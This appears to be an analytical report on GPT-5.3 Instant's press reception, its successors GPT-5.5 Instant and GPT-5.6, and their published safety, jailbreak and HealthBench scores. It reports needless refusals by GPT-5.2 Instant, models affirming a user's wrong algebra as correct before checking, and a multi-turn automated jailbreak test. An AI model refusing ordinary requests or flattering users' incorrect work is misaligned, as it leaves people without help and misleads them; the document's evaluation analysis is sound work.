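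The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that the newly answered requests explain the lower scores. OpenAI changed the model's tone, caveats and refusals in the same update, and any of these could have affected the results. For example, a safe answer about self-harm usually depends on recognizing danger and offering support. In its October 2025 examples, OpenAI shows a model suggesting that a frightened user with delusions breathe slowly and name five things they can see. Users of GPT-5.2 complained about getting similar advice when they weren't upset. Training the model to drop it could have made some self-harm answers worse without changing how often the model refused. But that would probably have lowered the mental health score too, since such advice is most useful there, and that score barely moved.

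The trade-off is most plausible for sexual content, where both cards show a decline and OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 Instant refuse fewer requests, but the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI could check without training another model by taking the conversations that GPT-5.2 Instant passed and GPT-5.3 Instant failed, then counting how many the older model had refused. Fewer refusals would be the likely cause if the older model had refused most of them, but not if it had mostly given safe answers. OpenAI has published neither this count nor a controlled experiment on the model.

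## Reception, and the models that followed

The lower safety scores drew little comment in March. The Decoder mentioned trade-offs on safety and VentureBeat asked OpenAI about adult content, but most coverage focused on the model's manner, as OpenAI's announcement did. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking two days after GPT-5.3 Instant, which probably cut the discussion short.

### What the press repeated and what it tested

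Many of the favorable articles restated the launch post. MacRumors and Ticong, for example, repeated OpenAI's claims about refusals, accuracy and web answers. This is ordinary news reporting, but it adds no evidence that the claims are true, and it can overstate them. MacRumors wrote that the model "will no longer" over-caveat after assuming bad intent, whereas OpenAI promised only to reduce unnecessary caveats. Ticong wrote that ChatGPT's writing abilities "also see a lift", a claim OpenAI had made without giving any figures.

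TechInformed interpreted the release as dealing more with "production friction points" than with new benchmark records. That seems right for companies that build on the model, since a needless refusal in a customer-service tool leaves a customer without an answer. But TechInformed based this view on OpenAI's change log and didn't report a test of its own.

For his TechRadar comparison, Schwartz tested both models on three prompts besides the ones about burnt toast and forgotten grocery bags. One asked for an explanation of quantum computing as if to a teenager in a classroom. GPT-5.2 kept reassuring him that the subject is hard. GPT-5.3 Instant dropped the reassurance but sounded to him like a teacher trying to be cool. Another prompt asked about a smelly dishwasher. GPT-5.2 opened with a short lecture on the causes of odors, while GPT-5.3 Instant listed the likely causes right away, then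 added soothing asides, including that the problem is "very fixable".

The remaining prompt tested web answers by asking for the year's most surprising AI developments and why they matter to ordinary people. Schwartz found the new answer more focused than the old one but saw little synthesis of sources in it. The passage he quotes describes AI assistants becoming everyday tools, a development that would have surprised few people in March 2026. Overall, he found the new model more concise and quicker to get to the point.

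A second trial had a different result. Dogra (2026), in *New Update Makes GPT-5.3 Instant More Useful For Everyday Tasks*, an article for the data science site Analytics Vidhya, gave GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant three prompts modeled on OpenAI's examples. He asked for the biggest signing of the previous year's Indian Premier League (a cricket competition), a short poem about wars over oil and other resources, and a ten-year career plan for becoming a general manager in logistics. Despite the article's headline, he did "not see much of a difference" between the answers.

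Dogra's suggested explanation was that OpenAI may have removed occasional bad answers, so users would notice a difference only on prompts that GPT-5.2 Instant would have handled awkwardly. This fits his own experience. He also writes that GPT-5.2 Instant had refused his requests for no good reason, and none of his three test prompts was likely to provoke a refusal.

Some arithmetic supports him. If the update noticeably improves one answer in 20, a trial with three ordinary prompts has about an 86% chance of showing no improvement (0.95³ ≈ 0.857). Schwartz chose prompts that tend to bring out the fault, so he had a much better chance of seeing a change. The two trials are therefore compatible. I expect most everyday use to look like Dogra's result, and the complaints that led to the update to look like Schwartz's.

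Blind votes would be better evidence than either, but the coverage doesn't seem to have included a dated score for GPT-5.3 Instant on Arena, the site where visitors vote between anonymous answers. A change of this kind would also be hard to detect in a ranking. If the new model won every vote on that one answer in 20 and half of the rest, it would win 52.5% of votes, a lead of about 17 points on Arena's scale. It would take roughly 1,500 votes to tell that from a tie.

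### Too direct for some users

Other people disliked the quality that Schwartz praised. iWeaver, a software vendor, asked two models to play a senior product manager who politely turns down an intern's idea for a social chat feature in a calculator app. It found GPT-5.3 Instant's reply more direct and "harder", and less considerate of the intern's feelings. The vendor also claimed that some people who use ChatGPT for role-play and emotional support had gone back to GPT-5.2.

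This is weak evidence. The older model in the test was GPT-5.2 Thinking, so the difference may come from its longer reasoning rather than the update. The blog doesn't give the number of users who went back, and only paying users could. Still, the complaint is plausible, since a model that offers less comfort will disappoint people who came for it. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) notes that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can trigger a backlash.

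A developer building a legal product asked to keep access to GPT-5.3 beyond its planned shutdown. The developer wrote that newer models sometimes added reasoning when a narrower answer based on the supplied documents would be better, and that they used more tokens without giving better answers. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5.3 Instant as better at adding its own knowledge to what it finds, but this customer valued it for sticking to the source. That preference is sensible for legal work, because a lawyer has to be able to trace each statement to a document.

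### GPT-5.3 Instant Mini

On April 9, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, the smaller model that took over when a user reached the limit for GPT-5.3 Instant. Users couldn't select it from the model menu. OpenAI described it as more natural in conversation and better at keeping track of context than GPT-5 Instant Mini.

GPT-5.3 Instant stopped being the default on May 5, but its Mini version remained the fallback until OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini on July 6. For those two months, users who ran out of GPT-5.5 Instant messages dropped back to a 5.3 model. OpenAI said the new Mini model was better at matching its tone to the conversation, less repetitive, and less likely to give "overly structured" answers.

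### GPT-5.5 Instant and the algebra example

GPT-5.5 Instant became the everyday model on May 5, nine weeks after GPT-5.3 Instant came out. OpenAI had never made a GPT-5.4 Instant, so it compared the new model with GPT-5.3 Instant, which now gave the weaker response in each pair of examples.

In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the launch post, a user uploads some algebra and asks "look okay?" The equation is

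√(x + 7) = x − 1.

Squaring both sides gives x + 7 = x² − 2x + 1, which simplifies to x² − 3x − 6 = 0. The user moved the terms incorrectly and got x² − x − 6 = 0, whose solutions are 3 and −2, then discarded −2.

GPT-5.3 Instant first calls the work "clean and correct". It then tries x = 3 in the original equation, finds that √10 doesn't equal 2, and concludes that the equation has no real solution. GPT-5.5 Instant also first approves the work, then finds that 3 fails. But it goes back, finds the slip, and gets the right answer, (3 + √33)/2, or about 4.37.

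The newer model clearly did better, but both models told the user that wrong work was correct before checking it. A student who read only the first line of either answer would have thought the work was right. An Instant model usually starts answering right away, so it may not catch a mistake until partway through its reply.

A second pair of answers, about where to drink tea in San Francisco, demonstrates personalization. GPT-5.5 Instant bases its suggestions on a tea house the user already visits. OpenAI says the older answer reflects only the user's city, but GPT-5.3 Instant also recommends one café as a place to relax "after climbing", which suggests it had some of the user's history. OpenAI evidently runs at least some launch examples on accounts with memories. That makes it more likely that the planned move to New York in the March dating answer came from memory, though it doesn't prove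 it.

### Factual errors in the successor's tests

OpenAI reported a 52.5% drop in hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts for GPT-5.5 Instant. It also reported that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in conversations that users had flagged. Both reductions are larger than any OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3 Instant in March.

OpenAI also describes its method more clearly than it did in March. According to the new system card, a language model with web access checks each answer for factual errors. OpenAI then calculates the share of claims that contain an error and the share of answers that contain at least one. It used three sets of prompts: fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, the user-flagged failures, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly better on all three.

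The user-flagged test may again favor the newer model, since its conversations came from users of "our prior models", which could include GPT-5.3 Instant. Also, "52.5% fewer" false claims could describe a count or a rate. If a model cuts its answers from 20 claims to 10, it will make half as many false claims even if it is no more accurate. The rates in the card avoid that problem, and OpenAI found improvements on those too, so GPT-5.5 Instant is very probably the more accurate model.

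### Safety scores against a lower baseline

GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on most of the safety tests, which again measure the share of outputs that don't break OpenAI's policy.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Failure rate, 5.3 to 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 0.867 | 0.703 | 13.3% to 29.7% |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | 14.3% to 19.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | 15.5% to 19.0% |
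| Hate and harassment | 0.904 | 0.827 | 9.6% to 17.3% |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0% to 5.7% |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | 11.6% to 12.2% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.925 | 0.934 | 7.5% to 6.6% |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.927 | 0.957 | 7.3% to 4.3% |
| Mental health, long conversations | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0% to 0.1% |
| Emotional reliance, long conversations | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.5% to 3.7% |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 0.924 | 0.913 | 7.6% to 8.7% |

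Among the first eight rows, OpenAI found only the declines in graphic violence and sexual content statistically significant. It used McNemar's test, which counts only the conversations that one model passed and the other failed. If the extremism test has 53 conversations, as its scores suggest, GPT-5.5 Instant failed three that GPT-5.3 Instant passed, and the reverse never happened. A split that lopsided would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

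OpenAI is right about the individual rows, but the pattern across them is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.5 Instant also scored lower on all four tests with images, so 13 of the 15 scores fell. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, that many declines would happen less than 1% of the time. The tests surely overlap, so the true probability is higher.

The bigger problem is the choice of baseline. OpenAI tests each new model for significant changes against the one it replaces, and GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored worse than GPT-5.2 Instant in some categories. The failure rate on sexual content involving minors rose from 9.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 15.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 19.0% for its successor, but OpenAI did not mark the second increase as significant. The successor's self-harm score of 0.878 is close to GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.884, but GPT-5.2 Instant had scored 0.936.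 Testing each model only against its predecessor can miss a large decline that builds up over several releases. To its credit, OpenAI prints the older models' scores in the same table, so anyone can check the longer trend.

The decline in graphic violence may matter less than its size suggests. OpenAI defines the category narrowly as gratuitous gore, excluding violent role-play and help with real violence. It also restricts gore further for users it believes are under 18.

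The new model's emotional reliance score fell, though OpenAI says the decline wasn't significant and that it saw no increase in bad answers in live use. But this was the only test of long conversations on which GPT-5.3 Instant had beaten GPT-5.2 Instant, and the new model arrived with features that draw on a user's past chats, files and email. Axios pointed out that the changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT. The timing makes the decline worth more attention, even though it could be noise, because people get attached more easily to a model that knows more about them.

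### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In OpenAI's test, automated attackers probe the model over several turns, adapt to its replies and escalate. A grader then judges whether the replies would meaningfully help someone do harm. OpenAI reports the worst case, so the model has to withstand every attack.

GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant here too. OpenAI calls the result "directional rather than definitive" because it is still changing the test, and because the results vary more as attackers get more attempts. The second reason is a good one, since repeated attempts turn small differences between models, or a few mistakes by the grader, into large gaps. If one model resists 99% of attempts and another 98%, the first will resist all 50 independent attempts about 61% of the time and the second about 36%. So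 GPT-5.3 Instant was probably somewhat harder to jailbreak, but this test can't show by how much.

### Health scores that partly recovered

The HealthBench results, adjusted for length, show GPT-5.3 Instant as a low point between two better models.

| Test | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.6 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | 23.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 |
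| HealthBench Consensus | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 35.7 | 32.9 | 38.4 |

OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant and reports gains of 1.8, 2.7 and 5.5 points, with Consensus flat. Against GPT-5.2 Instant, the gains shrink to 0.8 points on the main test and 2.7 on Professional, and the newer model is slightly behind on the other two. Some of the improvement therefore only returned ChatGPT to its December level. Of the four models in the table, which also includes GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant came last on three tests and tied for last on the main one.

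The new model's answers were also longer again, averaging 1,922 characters on the main test, 11% more than GPT-5.3 Instant's 1,724. On the test for clinicians they were 21% longer. OpenAI was advertising the new model's answers as "tighter and more to-the-point" at the time. That may have been true on other subjects, but on health questions GPT-5.3 Instant gave shorter answers and scored worse because of it.

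### The first Instant model rated High

GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The ratings come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks abilities that could lead to severe harm. A High rating in cybersecurity means that a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

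OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests at very high reasoning effort, but ChatGPT runs the model at low effort, so users got a less capable model than the test results suggest. At the high setting, its results closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking's, but it did poorly on long tasks and fell well behind GPT-5.5 Thinking.

The biology results were mixed. The model beat the median expert's 22.1% on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments. It scored below the experts' 54% on a test about published lab procedures, and below the 36.4% mark on a test built from unpublished ones. On a fourth test, about practical know-how, it beat the experts' 80% only if OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. The rating looks like a reasonable precaution, since a model may be able to answer questions it refuses.

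### Long answers and bullet points

In its May 5 launch post for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI promised less verbosity, less formatting, fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and fewer emojis, which shows what it thought was wrong with GPT-5.3 Instant's style. These changes evidently weren't enough, because on May 28 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to produce "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses".

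With another update on June 24, OpenAI again promised less templated formatting and said the model should adapt when users push back instead of repeating its original approach. On August 6, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model added to ChatGPT in July. The company promised more focused answers and less unnecessary formatting. It also said the updated model would correct users when agreeing wouldn't help them, so OpenAI was still working on sycophancy.

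That makes four announcements in about three months that dealt with formatting, length or both. An example in the August post shows why the fault persists. When a user asks whether they can bike to Ocean Beach in San Francisco after work without getting soaked, GPT-5.5 Instant answers "Probably yes", then adds bullets on rain, wind and temperature, a caveat about mist that could leave a cotton shirt clammy, and a warning about rip currents. Each detail is true or at least plausible, and a rip-current warning could save a swimmer's life, but this user was going for a bike ride. A model that can't identify which details matter to the user will tend to include them all.

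GPT-5.6 Sol's reply is much shorter and identifies the headwind as the real issue. It ends by offering to watch the forecast and asks, "Want me to?" The offer is explicit rather than a teaser, but ChatGPT was still ending replies with an offer after two changes of model.

### When GPT-5.3 Instant was withdrawn

In May, OpenAI said paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, which would be until about August 5. OpenAI's usual 90-day period would end on August 3. The release notes give retirement dates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but not for GPT-5.3 Instant, so the exact day is uncertain and early August is the best estimate. GPT-5.2 stayed available nine days past its planned date, and GPT-5.3 Instant could have done the same.

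The API shutdown date is firmer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company told developers on May 8 it would retire "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" and the GPT-5.2 version. According to Make's *OpenAI: Deprecation of select GPT models by August 10, 2026*, a help page for users of its app-connecting software, OpenAI would shut down both on August 10.

Developers who used the model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had a different schedule. On April 13, Srilakshmi C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, confirmed that a preview version would retire on June 1. The version named in that answer is dated December 11, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, so the moderator may have confused the two models.

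Once the API version is gone, outsiders can no longer run the comparisons that nobody published while it was available, such as one of refusal rates on XSTest.

### The everyday model in December 2026

GPT-5.5 Instant was the default for three months. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the everyday model on the Free and Go plans and gave users there unlimited text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse. Plus and Pro users got the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, which now handled both quick answers and deeper reasoning, with a slider to choose between them. OpenAI wanted higher settings to feel like the same model taking more time rather than a different model.

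That change turned "Instant" from a separate model, as GPT-5.3 Instant had been, into a setting on a shared one, at least for paying users. In September, OpenAI also stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from Instant to reasoning, except for safety reasons.

OpenAI reported that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer answers containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant did, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer. Multiplying these figures with the 52.5% from May would not give the total improvement over GPT-5.3 Instant, because the May figure is based on claims and the August figures are based on answers.

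On October 7, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to GPT-6. Paying users got GPT-6 Sol, and Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna starting the next day. GPT-6 can begin an answer while it is still thinking and add to it later, which makes the distinction between Instant and Thinking a little less clear. Also on October 7, OpenAI updated "chat-latest", the API name it had introduced with GPT-5.5 Instant.

The most recent change came in November. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) reported on November 25 that GPT-6.2 Sol was now ChatGPT's default and that OpenAI would retire GPT-5.6 on December 23. The new default may not extend to the Free and Go plans, which OpenAI's October announcement put on GPT-6 Luna.

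Some users objected to losing GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) described fans who considered GPT-6.2 inferior and quoted the reaction "this is painful". Users don't seem to have objected in the same way to losing GPT-5.3 Instant.
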